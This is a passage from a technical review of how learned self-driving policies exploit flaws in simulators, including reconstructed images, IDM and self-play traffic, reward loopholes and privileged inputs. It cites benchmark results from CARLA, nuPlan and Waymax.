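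comma.ai shipped steering trained with redrawn images in openpilot 0.8.15, and speed control in version 0.9.0, so such policies can work in real cars. As with PilotNet, these policies learned by imitating recorded driving, not by maximizing a reward. Goff and colleagues describe the exploitation but do not give a score for it like NVIDIA's.

### Reinforcement learning in reconstructed and generated scenes

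Newer systems do use rewards to train policies on realistic simulated images. *RAD* (2025) describes itself as the first to use reinforcement learning to train a camera-to-action driving policy in photorealistic scenes made by Gaussian splatting. *AXE* (2026) fine-tuned a policy in 1,761 reconstructed scenes.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) reports that these scenes show blur, ghosting, missing regions and false geometry when the simulated camera moves to a new viewpoint. *SimVTA* (2026) adds that measures of image quality check only the recorded viewpoints, where the images are best. A search for dangerous scenarios can worsen these flaws by moving cars to positions in which no camera recorded them. *CriticalScenes* (2026), which generates near-collisions in reconstructed scenes, runs its images through a repair network because vehicles can be incomplete or malformed. People then remove bad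 cases that the automatic checks miss.

Poor images can lower a policy's score in simulation without the policy exploiting them. If a policy completes 90% of drives on a real road but only 75% in a reconstructed scene because blur hides some of the lane markings, it has lost accuracy on unfamiliar images, and the simulated rate understates its real performance. With exploitation, the simulated rate might instead rise from 75% to 95% during training while the real rate fell from 90% to 80%. Researchers would still have to show that the gain came from the images and not from the physics or the traffic.

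No published study seems to have shown that a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning exploits image errors in reconstructed or generated scenes, but this could plausibly happen. Images are sharpest near the recorded path, and the recorded driver usually drove safely, so a policy could earn rewards by steering toward sharper images.

The literature does describe precautions against image flaws. *OPTED* (2026) keeps the image-processing part of its policy fixed during fine-tuning so that it won't adapt to rendering artifacts. Its reinforcement learning takes place in a separate simulator without images, where a teacher policy learns from privileged map data. *DreamerAD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy in scenes generated by a neural network. It restricts candidate paths to those ending within 10 m lengthwise, 5 m sideways and 20° of the human's path, because the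 generated scenes become unreliable farther away.

The closest evidence comes from robots that handle objects. *PlayWorld* (2026) fine-tuned robot policies in video generated by a neural network, and found that policies could overfit to the generated world and get worse with prolonged training. However, errors in the video often did less damage than one might expect, and some randomness in the video helped. The experiment did not separate errors in the images from errors in how the objects moved.

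*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in simulation but lower in the real world. It proves that such a pair almost always exists when the set of possible policies is large enough. But the proof doesn't show that training will find the worse policy, or that image errors will cause the reversal.

Reconstructed images can also make a policy work better in reality. *REAP* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a parking policy in Gaussian-splatting scenes, and the policy transferred to a real vehicle better than policies trained in CARLA or in scenes built from surface meshes. Such studies could usefully add NVIDIA's left-right test by reconstructing the same road from two drives on opposite sides of the lane and running one policy in both versions. A policy that exploits the reconstruction would shift toward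 whichever side the recorded car took, while errors that occur only because blur makes the lane hard to see should not consistently follow that car.

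## How do learned policies exploit simulated traffic and scoring rules?

A policy that trains for years of simulated time adapts to the traffic around it, so part of its score may come from maneuvers that work only among simulated drivers. It also learns to exploit any loopholes in the scoring rule.

### What a policy can learn from IDM traffic

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) gives each simulated car the acceleration

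a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], where s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv/(2√(ab)).

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and Δv the speed at which that gap closes. When the gap is much shorter than s*, the last term dominates and the car brakes. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, the target speed is 15 m/s, the minimum gap s₀ is 1 m and the time gap T is 1.5 seconds. The acceleration constant a is 1 m/s² and the braking constant b is 3 m/s².

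Suppose a policy driving at 6 m/s cuts in 3 m ahead of an IDM car going 10 m/s. Then s* is 27.5 m, and the formula gives a braking rate of more than 80 m/s², about eight times what good tires allow. Even if the simulator caps braking at 8 m/s², the IDM car avoids a collision because it brakes without delay and needs a gap of only about 1 m. A person who takes 0.75 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 4.1 m and would hit the policy's car. In training, the maneuver saves time and incurs no collision penalty, so the policy is likely to repeat it.

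IDM controls only a car's speed. The car keeps to a fixed path, usually the center of its lane, so a policy trained in this traffic gets no practice with drivers who change lanes. IDM cars also don't always give way, because they react only to the vehicle ahead of them. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows one that follows its lane through a junction and into the ego vehicle's path.

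Some simulators also delete road users. The one used for *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* removes any vehicle that collides, leaves the road or reaches its goal. A policy trained there never encounters wreckage and could learn that a blocked lane soon clears. The study did not measure whether policies learn this.

### Conventions that only copies share

In *self-play*, copies of the policy control the other road users. According to *TerraZero* (2026), the appeal is that the traffic improves along with the policy, so training gets harder without anyone designing harder scenarios. The copies can also change lanes and negotiate, which IDM cars can't do. However, because the copies learn together, they can settle on conventions that people don't follow.

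Consider two cars that meet at a crossing without signs. In many countries, the car coming from the right goes first. Copies of a policy could just as well learn that the car from the left goes first. The reward would be the same, because either convention prevents collisions as long as everyone follows it. But if a policy that has learned the left-hand rule meets a person who follows the right-hand rule, the conventions clash:

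| Person approaches from | Person | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's right | Goes | Goes | Collision |
| The policy's left | Waits | Waits | Standoff |

A self-play test would show no collisions, however long it ran. *SPACeR* (2025) calls divergence from human behavior one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) adds human driving data to self-play training.

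### GIGAFLOW: strong results in unfamiliar traffic

The best-known success of self-play in driving came from GIGAFLOW, a simulator built at Apple. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained in it for 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The policy controlled all the cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, up to 150 in each simulated world.

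Each copy had randomly chosen reward weights. Some copies drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic. No copy could observe another's weights, so each had to cope with drivers whose behavior it could not predict. This makes it harder for the copies to rely on a single convention.

Without further training, the policy then outperformed the best systems built specifically for CARLA and for nuPlan and Waymax, two simulators that start from recorded real traffic. The other vehicles followed CARLA's own rules or variants of IDM, which the policy had not encountered in training. Self-play policies can therefore work well in unfamiliar simulated traffic.

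Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also reviewed every collision in nuPlan and Waymax:

| Benchmark | Collisions | Causes, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 15 in 1,118 scenarios | 9 from invalid starting positions or sensor noise, 4 from pedestrians who walked into the car, 2 from other vehicles that ran a light |
| Waymax | 187 in 44,097 scenarios | 104 from IDM vehicles, for example swerving into the car; 78 from scenes that began with a collision; 5 avoidable and the policy's fault |

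They were judging their own policy, and what counts as unavoidable is partly a matter of opinion, but they published videos of all the cases. Even if every Waymax collision were the policy's fault, its at-fault collision rate would be only 0.4%. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) point out in *CaRL* that the route information in Waymax revealed which lane the human driver had used, which makes the test easier.

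In self-play, the GIGAFLOW policy drove an average of more than 3 million km between incidents. This figure isn't comparable to the average of about 829,000 km that American drivers travel per police-reported crash. For this test, the researchers reduced the random disturbances to vehicle motion and set every copy of the policy to prioritize safety, so it shared the road only with careful versions of itself. They say that claims about real roads will have to wait until someone transfers such policies out of simulation.

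*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* reports that policies trained in self-play also drove robustly from real-world observations after their perception was lightly adapted. This is encouraging for perception, but it doesn't establish that the policies can negotiate with human drivers.

### The Tartu study: collisions are rare, but so is obeying the signs

Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce GIGAFLOW's results with PufferDrive, an open-source simulator, and hope to run a policy on a real car in Tartu. Their map has 436 km of lanes. Each training run placed 32 vehicles in a square 200 m wide and lasted 20 to 40 seconds. The vehicles had random reward weights, as in GIGAFLOW, and random variations in tire grip, steering and acceleration that the policy could not observe. Without the variations in steering and acceleration, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA.

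The team trained two neural networks, each about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's. The smaller one, which uses a simple design called Deep Sets, went through 630 years of driving. The other, a transformer, went through 57 years because it is slower to run. Both did much worse than GIGAFLOW:

| Test | Deep Sets | Transformer | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 test routes, driving score | 30 | 29 | 93 |
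| CARLA Longest6, driving score | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax, runs with a collision | 4.3% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with each infraction. The low scores don't measure exploitation alone, because the networks were smaller and, unlike GIGAFLOW's, had never trained on CARLA's maps.

The researchers watched recordings of 110 red-light violations by the transformer policy. In about 16%, it used the oncoming lane to get around the red line. The reward weights explain why this can increase the policy's reward. At the highest weights, which the team used for testing, the policy loses 1 point for crossing a red line and about 0.025 points for each step it faces the wrong way in a lane. A two-second detour of 20 steps therefore loses about 0.5 points. Waiting is also a disadvantage because it delays the reward for the next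 waypoint.

The other 84% were probably not exploits, because the policy was trained on a different red-light rule from the one CARLA applies. In training, a car was penalized only if it touched the line while the light was red. CARLA also penalizes a car that has crossed the line but has not fully entered the intersection when the light changes. GIGAFLOW's policy rarely ran red lights, although Sisask and colleagues believe its rule was very similar to theirs. They suggest adding a penalty for driving through an intersection on red in any lane.

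The team chose not to include a penalty in the reward for driving past stop or yield signs, because the Tartu map doesn't distinguish between the two and yield signs are far more common. Of 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA, 62% occurred when there was no other vehicle to yield to. In another 24%, the policy stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign, and the remaining 14% were dangerous.

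To test whether the policy used stop lines, the researchers staged 63 encounters in Tartu between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its yielding changed in only one encounter. Copies of the policy had apparently learned to settle who goes first without using the stop line. A human driver on the main road would expect the car on the side road to wait, and might not brake.

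The policy also behaved unusually at crosswalks. When a pedestrian was crossing, it stopped in 14% of cases, drove past in front of the pedestrian in 15% and drove past behind in 71%. Simulated pedestrians follow fixed paths in training, so the space behind them is always safe, but a real pedestrian might hesitate or turn back.

Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation. In CARLA, the policy sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching. Both cars braked in time, but then neither moved out of the way. In 11% of the 56 Waymax failures they examined, the policy entered another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it. Both patterns fit a policy that has learned to rely on other vehicles making room, but neither proves it, because poor lane keeping would also cause some of these collisions.

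### The same policy in different traffic

A more direct test is to keep the policy fixed and replace the traffic around it. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* ran this test on 1,000 busy scenes from Waymo recordings, such as merges and blocked lanes. The table gives the share of scenes in which each driver caused a collision. The imitation model learned from recorded human driving, and PDM-Closed is a hand-written system that simulates 15 candidate paths and picks the best one.

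| Driver | Self-play traffic | IDM traffic | Imitation traffic | Log replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 0.5% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 21.2% |
| Imitation model | 3.5% | 14.3% | 4.3% | 8.7% |
| PDM-Closed | 0.9% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| IDM | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

The self-play policy caused eight times as many collisions in IDM traffic as among copies of itself. The researchers conclude that the policy has overfitted to the drivers it trained with.

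The other rows suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The imitation model had not trained in self-play, yet it too caused about four times as many collisions in IDM traffic as in self-play traffic. The self-play cars may be easy to drive among, perhaps because they are good at avoiding others. Log replay provides stronger evidence of overfitting. There, the self-play policy's collision rate was 42 times its rate among copies of itself, while the other drivers' rates rose by a factor of 2.4 to 3.4. Replayed cars can't make room for anyone, which hurts a driver that depends on cooperation. But the self-play policy also drove more assertively, reaching its goal in 64% of the replayed scenes compared with 21% for PDM-Closed, so it had more opportunities to collide.

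Longer training did not close the gap in collision rates between self-play traffic and IDM traffic. The researchers tested saved versions of the policy up to 100 billion agent steps, where one agent step is one vehicle moving for 0.1 seconds. With a simple reward for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, the collision rate in self-play traffic stayed close to zero. In IDM traffic it was about ten times higher and did not steadily improve. A more detailed reward, which also covered comfort and lane keeping, produced an even larger gap.

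This doesn't necessarily contradict GIGAFLOW's results, because GIGAFLOW trained for about ten times as many steps and randomized the reward weights, which the researchers consider an effective remedy. But their own policy with randomized weights, set to a normal driving style, still caused collisions in 3.7% of the scenes with IDM traffic. That is hardly better than the other policy's 4.0%, though the two policies also used different controls. Randomized weights may need training on GIGAFLOW's scale to make much difference.

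### How a traffic model can reverse a ranking

The choice of traffic also affects which driver looks best. Peng and colleagues replaced nuPlan's IDM traffic with a model trained on recorded driving. The vehicles that interact most with the ego vehicle follow this model, and the rest replay their recorded movements. Among the systems they tested were PDM-Closed and three that learned to imitate human drivers: PlanTF, Diffusion-Planner and RasterModel. They also ran the recorded human driver's path. Scores range from 0 to 100:

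| Driver | Random scenes, IDM | Random scenes, learned traffic | Hard scenes, IDM | Hard scenes, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 75.86 | 94.25 | 68.80 | 85.85 |
| PDM-Closed | 91.64 | 90.62 | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| PlanTF | 78.86 | 84.98 | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| Diffusion-Planner | 83.21 | 88.46 | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| RasterModel | 68.64 | 66.28 | 52.44 | 51.12 |

On the hard scenes, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed leads PlanTF by about 15 points in IDM traffic but trails it by 6 in learned traffic. Peng and colleagues suggest that rule-based systems benefit from IDM's simple behavior. PDM-Closed uses IDM to generate its candidate paths, so it may well suit IDM traffic.

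These scores show that the results depend on the traffic model, but not that PDM-Closed exploits IDM. PDM-Closed was not trained by reinforcement learning in IDM traffic, although its developers may have tuned it there. The scores may also have changed because the learned traffic favors its rivals. PlanTF and the new traffic model both learned from human driving, so they may interact well for the same reason that copies do in self-play. However, RasterModel also imitates human driving, and its scores fell slightly.

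The recorded human's scores show that a low score can be misleading. The same recorded driving scores 18 points higher when the benchmark changes its traffic. The recorded path was safe among the vehicles originally around it, but the IDM cars move differently and the recording can't react to them. This reverses the usual problem of log replay, in which the traffic can't react to the driver being tested. Jaeger and colleagues found the same effect in another set of nuPlan scenes, where the recorded human scored 93.5 with replayed traffic and 80.3 with IDM. The high score in learned traffic doesn't prove that this traffic is realistic, because many of its vehicles repeat the recording.

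Changing one behavior of the simulated cars at a time would give stronger evidence of exploitation. For example, researchers could give IDM cars a reaction delay of 0.75 seconds and check whether a policy that cuts in closely starts to crash. They could also train one policy with the delay and one without, then test both policies in traffic with and without it.

### Rewards for standing still

Some loopholes come from the reward itself. Jaeger and colleagues studied the reward used for Roach, an earlier driving policy for CARLA. It sums several terms, including one for driving at a desired speed, and the desired speed is zero at a red light. Some policies learned to stop at a light and stay there after it turned green.

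A simplified version of the speed term shows why a policy might learn to stay stopped at traffic lights. The reward at each step is 1 − |v − v*|/6, where v is the car's speed and v* is the desired speed, 6 m/s on green and zero on red. CARLA's lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly. If a light is red for 40 seconds and green for 10, a car that never moves earns 80% of the maximum reward with no risk of hitting anything. Many of the policies eventually started driving through green lights, but they still slowed down when approaching them, presumably because this raised the chance of catching the next red.

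Whether standing still pays can also depend on the traffic. Jaeger and colleagues discuss an earlier reward that penalized only collisions and leaving the road. In reactive traffic, a parked car would get a perfect score. In log replay, recorded cars would run into it, so it would have to move. A flaw in the traffic thus hid a flaw in the reward. (The policy in question also learned from human driving, which gave it another reason to move.)

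### Do simpler rewards help?

Jaeger and colleagues' own policy, CaRL, earns points almost entirely for progress. At each step, its reward is

(percentage of the route completed in this step) × p₁ × p₂ × … − T.

Each factor p is 1, or lower if the car breaks a softer rule such as the speed limit. A collision or a red-light violation ends the run and subtracts T = 1 point. A policy can earn at most 100 points over the whole route, and a car waiting at a green light earns nothing.

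Whether the simpler reward helped depended on the number of samples per network update. With 256 samples, the policy achieved a driving score of 34 with the Roach reward and 21 with the simpler one. With 1,024 samples, the policy trained with the Roach reward stood still on many routes and its score fell to 2, while the simpler reward raised the score to 38. The best scores for the two rewards were only 4 points apart. Most of CaRL's later improvement, to 64, came with 30 times as much training data and a wider field of view. The simpler reward made training on that much data practical because larger updates no longer caused the policy to stop driving.

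The researchers had to adjust even this reward, because a nuPlan run lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner, and a car that had finished had no more reward to lose by crashing. They added a small bonus for each step without a major infraction. A parked car also receives this bonus, so the bonus must be small compared with the reward for progress.

CaRL scored 91.3 in nuPlan with replayed traffic and 90.6 with IDM traffic, while Diffusion-Planner's score dropped from 89.6 to 82.7. CaRL had trained with both kinds of traffic in equal proportion, which probably helped, but the researchers did not test it with a third kind. A policy trained with a simple reward can still overfit to traffic. The self-play policy that caused eight times as many collisions among IDM cars had trained with only three reward terms.

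## What happens when a policy relies on information a real car would not have?

CaRL, whose simple reward helped it score 64 in CARLA, reads the positions of other road users directly from the simulator. A real car would have to estimate them from its sensors. What such a score says about a complete vehicle depends on whether the policy uses privileged information during the test or only during training:

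| Set-up | Input during the test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged policy | Privileged information, such as the position of a hidden pedestrian | A driver with full information can handle the scenario | Whether any policy limited to sensors could do the same |
| Student that imitates a privileged expert | Simulated cameras and other sensors | The student can drive from sensor data in simulation | Whether it would cope with real images, physics and traffic |
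| Planner with perfect detections | Exact versions of what perception software would report with errors | The planner chooses well when perception works | How perception errors and delays would change its choices |

Privileged policies and planners with perfect detections often overlap in practice, because many simulators list every nearby object, visible or not.

### Learning by Cheating

A policy that drives from camera images has to recognize what is on the road and decide what to do about it. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) separated these tasks in *Learning by Cheating*. They first trained a privileged agent on about four hours of driving by CARLA's autopilot, giving it an overhead map with the true positions of lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. They then trained a student to reproduce the agent's planned path using only images from one front camera, the car's speed and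 a command such as "turn left".

In a town and weather that were new to it, the student reached its goal on every route of the original CARLA benchmark. The best earlier system did so on 90% of the routes with traffic. That benchmark did not count collisions or red-light violations as failures. On a stricter benchmark, where a serious collision counted as a failure, the student completed 85% of the routes in dense traffic, compared with 67% for the earlier system.

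This improvement came from the extra training data that the privileged agent could supply, not from the privileged map alone. In one comparison, a student that copied the autopilot directly succeeded on 20% of routes, and one that copied the privileged agent succeeded on 16%. A recording contains only the action the driver took, but the agent can compute a path for every command and from any position, including those the student reaches by mistake. Training on the paths for all commands raised success to 96%, and adding positions from the student's own driving raised it to 100%.

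According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), *Learning by Cheating* was influential because the final policy still needed only sensors. Many later teams used hand-written experts as teachers. A popular one, PDM-Lite, uses the exact position and motion of every road user to project their movements two seconds ahead, and stops if the car's path would cross another vehicle's.

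### A pedestrian the student cannot see

Suppose a car approaches a parked van at 10 m/s while a pedestrian behind the van walks toward the road. The expert has the pedestrian's position and starts braking early. The student's camera image shows only a van. In other recordings, the image looks the same but nobody is behind the van, so the expert drives past at 10 m/s.

A policy that sees only the image cannot reproduce both of the expert's behaviors when the images look the same. Suppose a pedestrian is hidden in 5% of these images, and the expert's target speed is zero in those cases and 10 m/s in the rest. The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average, 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5 m/s, and the one that minimizes absolute error is the median, 10 m/s. Neither would stop the car for the pedestrian. *RAIL* (2026) calls this kind of mismatch an "irreducible imitation gap".

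A careful human driver would pass every such van more slowly, in case someone steps out. The expert never demonstrates this caution, because it has no reason to slow down for a van with nobody behind it. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a car in fog copies one that drove in clear weather.

The student may also learn a false cue. Once the expert starts braking, the next recorded frames show a falling speed and more braking. The student can therefore reduce its training error by learning to keep slowing whenever the car is already slowing, but this rule never starts the braking. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes a version in which a hazard makes the expert brake, braking turns on a brake light on the dashboard, and the student learns to brake when the light is on. *Causal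 Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes the more general problem that extra input can make an imitator worse.

*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) reports a false cue in a planner that had learned from the expert driver PDM-Lite. The expert pulls out around an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is free, so in its recordings a car that has turned outward always has a clear road. The researchers rotated the planner's car by hand while traffic was approaching, and at about 10 to 15 degrees its planned speed jumped to normal driving speed.

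Early braking also means that the training data has few images of a pedestrian just ahead of a fast car, because the expert has slowed down by the time the pedestrian comes into view. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, describe a night-time run in which the headlights lit up a pedestrian only a few frames before the car hit them. They think the student had not learned to brake in that situation.

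In the same study, the researchers adjusted the expert, PDM-Lite, to brake later and more sharply, so that it stopped about 4 m from a pedestrian who was by then easier to see. Students trained on the new recordings had about a quarter as many pedestrian collisions, while the expert's own collision rate did not change. Sharp braking is also a clearer signal to imitate than gradual slowing, so visibility may not explain the whole improvement.

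Restricting the student's view had a smaller effect when Grislain and colleagues trained policies to imitate recorded human drivers in Waymax. Collisions occurred in 22.2% of runs with a full view of the scene and in 25.2% with a view limited to a forward cone reaching 4 m. Adding penalties for collisions and for leaving the road lowered these rates to 21.2% and 24.7%. The penalties helped even with a full view, so their benefit is not specific to missing information.

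### LEAD: an expert with less information

Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, redesigned PDM-Lite to make it easier to imitate. They identified mismatches in visibility, in uncertainty and in *intent*, meaning the route that the car is supposed to follow:

| Mismatch | Original set-up | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | The expert reacts to road users and signals that the student's sensors cannot detect | The expert ignores road users and traffic lights outside the camera's view, taking darkness and weather into account. It drives no faster than the speed limit or the usual flow of nearby traffic |
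| Uncertainty | The expert has exact speeds and accelerations | The expert brakes for visible hazards nearby, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming vehicles when it turns across their path |
| Intent | The expert has a detailed route, while the student has one point ahead | The student receives the previous, current and next points, and its network combines them with the scene earlier |

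The student's estimate of another car's speed can be very uncertain. Suppose the student locates an oncoming car with a typical error of 0.2 m in each frame. If it estimates the car's speed from two frames 0.1 seconds apart, the typical error is √2 × 0.2/0.1 = 2.8 m/s. An expert with access to the exact speed can safely turn through a narrow gap, but a student that copies the maneuver will sometimes misjudge the gap.

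The researchers tested each stage on Longest6 v2, which has 36 routes of about 2 km, and Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes of about 150 m. Each row below adds a change to the row above:

| Student | Driving score, Longest6 v2 | Driving score, Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on PDM-Lite's driving | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Trained on the LEAD expert's driving | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Network combines the target point with the scene earlier | 40.7 | 87.3 |
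| Three target points instead of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| More data, more sensors and a larger image network | 62 | 95.2 |

The first two students had the same network and the same amount of data, so the 11.5-point gain on Longest6 v2 comes from the change in the expert's behavior. Both versions of the expert scored 73 on Longest6 v2 and about 97 on Bench2Drive, so the expert itself did not get better.

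The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from visibility, because the researchers made the expert more cautious at the same time. An expert that slows down at night would probably produce safer students even if it still reacted to hidden pedestrians.

The final student still scored far below PDM-Lite in Town13, a CARLA town that the student had not trained in. Its normalized driving score, which corrects for route length, was 4.0, compared with 58.5 for PDM-Lite and 2.1 for the earlier student. The final student committed fewer infractions than the earlier one but completed less of its routes, 40% instead of 50%.

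Nguyen and colleagues also tested a camera-only version on recordings of real driving, with and without added CARLA data in training:

| Benchmark | Without CARLA data | With CARLA data | Reference driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 94.5 (human) |
| NAVSIM v2 | 28.3 | 31.4 | 51.3 (privileged planner) |
| Waymo end-to-end driving | 7.51 | 7.76 | 8.10 (human) |

These gains don't show that the expert's driving transfers to real roads. The researchers used only the perception labels from CARLA, such as object locations, and left out the expert's driving because its style differs from the human drivers'. The benchmarks also score planned paths of four or five seconds, without having the policy drive on and deal with its own mistakes.

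### Steering by target points

CARLA gives most policies their route as *target points*, which are coordinates at the center of the lane. These points were about 30 m apart on average in an older benchmark and can be up to 200 m apart in the current one.

Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) found in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* that policies trained only on recorded driving recover well from steering errors because of the target points they are given. Without these points, small errors should add up until the car is somewhere the recordings never show. The expert's path always passes through the target points, so a policy can learn to steer toward the next one. This brings a drifting car back to the center of the lane, even if the policy has not located the lane in the image.

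The researchers retrained two policies with simple commands, such as "turn right", in place of target points:

| Policy | Route input | Route completed | Route deviations per km | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | Target points | 84% | 0.00 | 39 |
| TransFuser | Commands | 56% | 0.86 | 32 |
| AIM | Target points | 86% | 0.00 | 26 |
| AIM | Commands | 50% | 0.96 | 27 |

Both policies lost their way without the target points. AIM's driving score hardly changed, though, probably because a car that covers less of its route has fewer opportunities for infractions. When the researchers forced cars out of their lane, TransFuser planned a path back if it had target points, while the version with commands got stuck on the sidewalk.

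The shortcut fails when the next point lies beyond a bend. In examples from Jaeger and colleagues, TransFuser and another policy headed straight for the point and cut across the oncoming lane. In one case, TransFuser had mapped the road fairly accurately, but its planned path did not follow the map. Replacing the part of the network that averaged away the location of image features reduced collisions with fixed objects from 1.04 to 0.55 per km.

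Nguyen and colleagues found that TransFuser's successor still relied on the route points. When a point was in the next lane, the policy steered sharply toward it and ignored the traffic there. When a point was behind the car, as can happen in a roundabout, the planned path sometimes broke down completely. After they changed how the network used the points, infractions generally fell, but the car left its route more often because steering back to the next point had been correcting some of its steering errors.

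In some tests, software outside the policy also steers toward these points. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) examined Bench2Drive's default controller, which turns a policy's planned path into steering. The controller steers toward the route's target point instead of following the policy's path if the angle to the target point is smaller than the angle to the path, or if the tracking error is large. In some scenarios, it did this in more than half the frames.

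The researchers disabled the override for two well-known policies, UniAD and VAD, on a ten-route version of the benchmark. They then corrected the distance to the target points, which had typically been 5 m ahead of the car in training but 65 m ahead for UniAD and 17 m for VAD in the test.

| Test set-up | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.4 | 52.4 |
| Without the steering override | 19.8 | 52.5 |
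| Also with target points at about the training distance | 26.1 | 59.3 |

Much of UniAD's original score therefore came from the controller. A simple program that ignored all sensors, drove at 5 m/s and steered toward the target points scored 48.6 under the default set-up, close to both policies. Ten routes are too few to read much into small differences, but UniAD's drop of 34 points is large, and its success rate fell from 30% to zero. (Policies can also do well by memorizing routes, which is a separate problem.)

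A real navigation system also supplies a route, so target points are not privileged information in themselves, but their precision is less realistic. CARLA places them accurately in the lane, and its simulated satellite positioning has random errors that a filter can reduce from about 0.7 m to less than 0.1 m. Real errors can last for many seconds, for example near tall buildings. In a lane 3.5 m wide, such an error of 1.75 m would move a point to the lane boundary, and a policy that steers toward it would straddle two lanes.

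### What perfect perception hides

Perfect detections are useful for finding planning errors, because if a planner crashes despite having the exact position of every relevant object, faulty perception is not the cause. Gerstenecker and colleagues gave their planner, PlanT 2.0, perfect detections and moved a construction site from the car's lane to the opposite lane. The planner still swerved as if the site were in its way.

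When a simulator gives a policy exact positions, instant updates and complete detections, a passed test is harder to interpret, because each of these removes a possible cause of failure. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s that can brake at 7 m/s² needs 16.1 m to stop. If perception takes an extra 0.5 seconds, the car travels another 7.5 m before it starts to brake, so it needs 23.6 m. If a pedestrian is 20 m ahead, the car with instant perception stops 3.9 m short, while the delayed car hits the pedestrian at about 7 m/s. Testing with simulated cameras may not reveal this problem, because CARLA's synchronous mode pauses the simulated world while the policy computes.

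Missed detections add further delay. Suppose the car brakes only after detecting the pedestrian in three frames in a row, at ten frames per second. A perfect detector needs three frames, while one that finds the pedestrian in 80% of frames needs 4.8 on average, so a car moving at 15 m/s travels another 2.6 m before braking. This assumes the misses are independent. But a detector that overlooks a dark coat in one frame is likely to overlook it in the next, so the delay can be much longer.

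Chen and colleagues replaced the true map with one that a network predicted from the camera image. The predicted maps looked good on recorded data, but small departures from familiar situations led to wrong maps and bad paths. The success rate was between 30% and 65%, depending on the training data and test conditions, while agents with the true map drove almost perfectly.

Their main student shows the same weakness in a different way. In a newer version of CARLA with different graphics, it completed 94% of the test town's routes in regular traffic and familiar weather, and the privileged agent completed 95%. In unfamiliar weather, the student completed 62%, while the privileged agent still completed 93%. Testing only the privileged agent would not have revealed this drop.

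PlanT 2.0 scored 92.4 on Bench2Drive, while TransFuser++, which also learned from PDM-Lite but uses a camera and lidar, scored 84.2. On CARLA's long validation routes, their normalized scores were 28.6 and 4.9, respectively. Perception probably accounts for much of the difference, but the two networks also differ in other ways.

A simulator's object list can also omit things that a camera would show. PlanT 2.0 does not receive the positions of fences, and it repeatedly hit them when it tried to make room for oncoming vehicles. The researchers also removed stationary pedestrians from its input, because the planner would otherwise wait for pedestrians who were programmed to start walking only when the car came closer. The planner's good scores therefore don't measure how it would respond to a child standing at the curb. Repeating the scenarios with simulated sensors would expose some of these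 problems.

### When privileged training is legitimate

The usual defense of privileged training is that the policy being tested does not have the privileged information. Chen and colleagues point out that their final student uses only its camera, speed and command, and that its scores measure driving without the map. If the expert taught it badly, those scores should be lower. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) applies the same standard to robots in general, requiring the student rather than the teacher to pass the final evaluation. It also warns against accidentally leaving exact speeds or a simulator's terrain map in the student's input.

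The same reasoning applies to a *critic*, a second network that estimates future reward during reinforcement learning. The critic can use the simulator's full state because the vehicle does not need the critic to drive.

This defense makes the test fair, but it doesn't close the imitation gap. *RAIL* proposes limiting the teacher during training to information that the student could recover from its own observations. Another idea is to give the student more guidance when it is uncertain. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (Haklidir, 2026) tested this on a simulated highway, measuring uncertainty by how much five networks' predictions of the student's next observation differed. When the simulator hid each vehicle half the time, the predictions still differed little because they covered only what the student would observe, so guidance fell to its minimum within about 3,000 of 50,000 training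 steps. Reducing guidance on a fixed schedule gave a higher average reward over three runs, 116.5 compared with 89.2.

A fair test also has to include situations where the missing information matters. On a route where nobody steps out from behind a parked van, a student that never slows down for vans can score as well as one that does.

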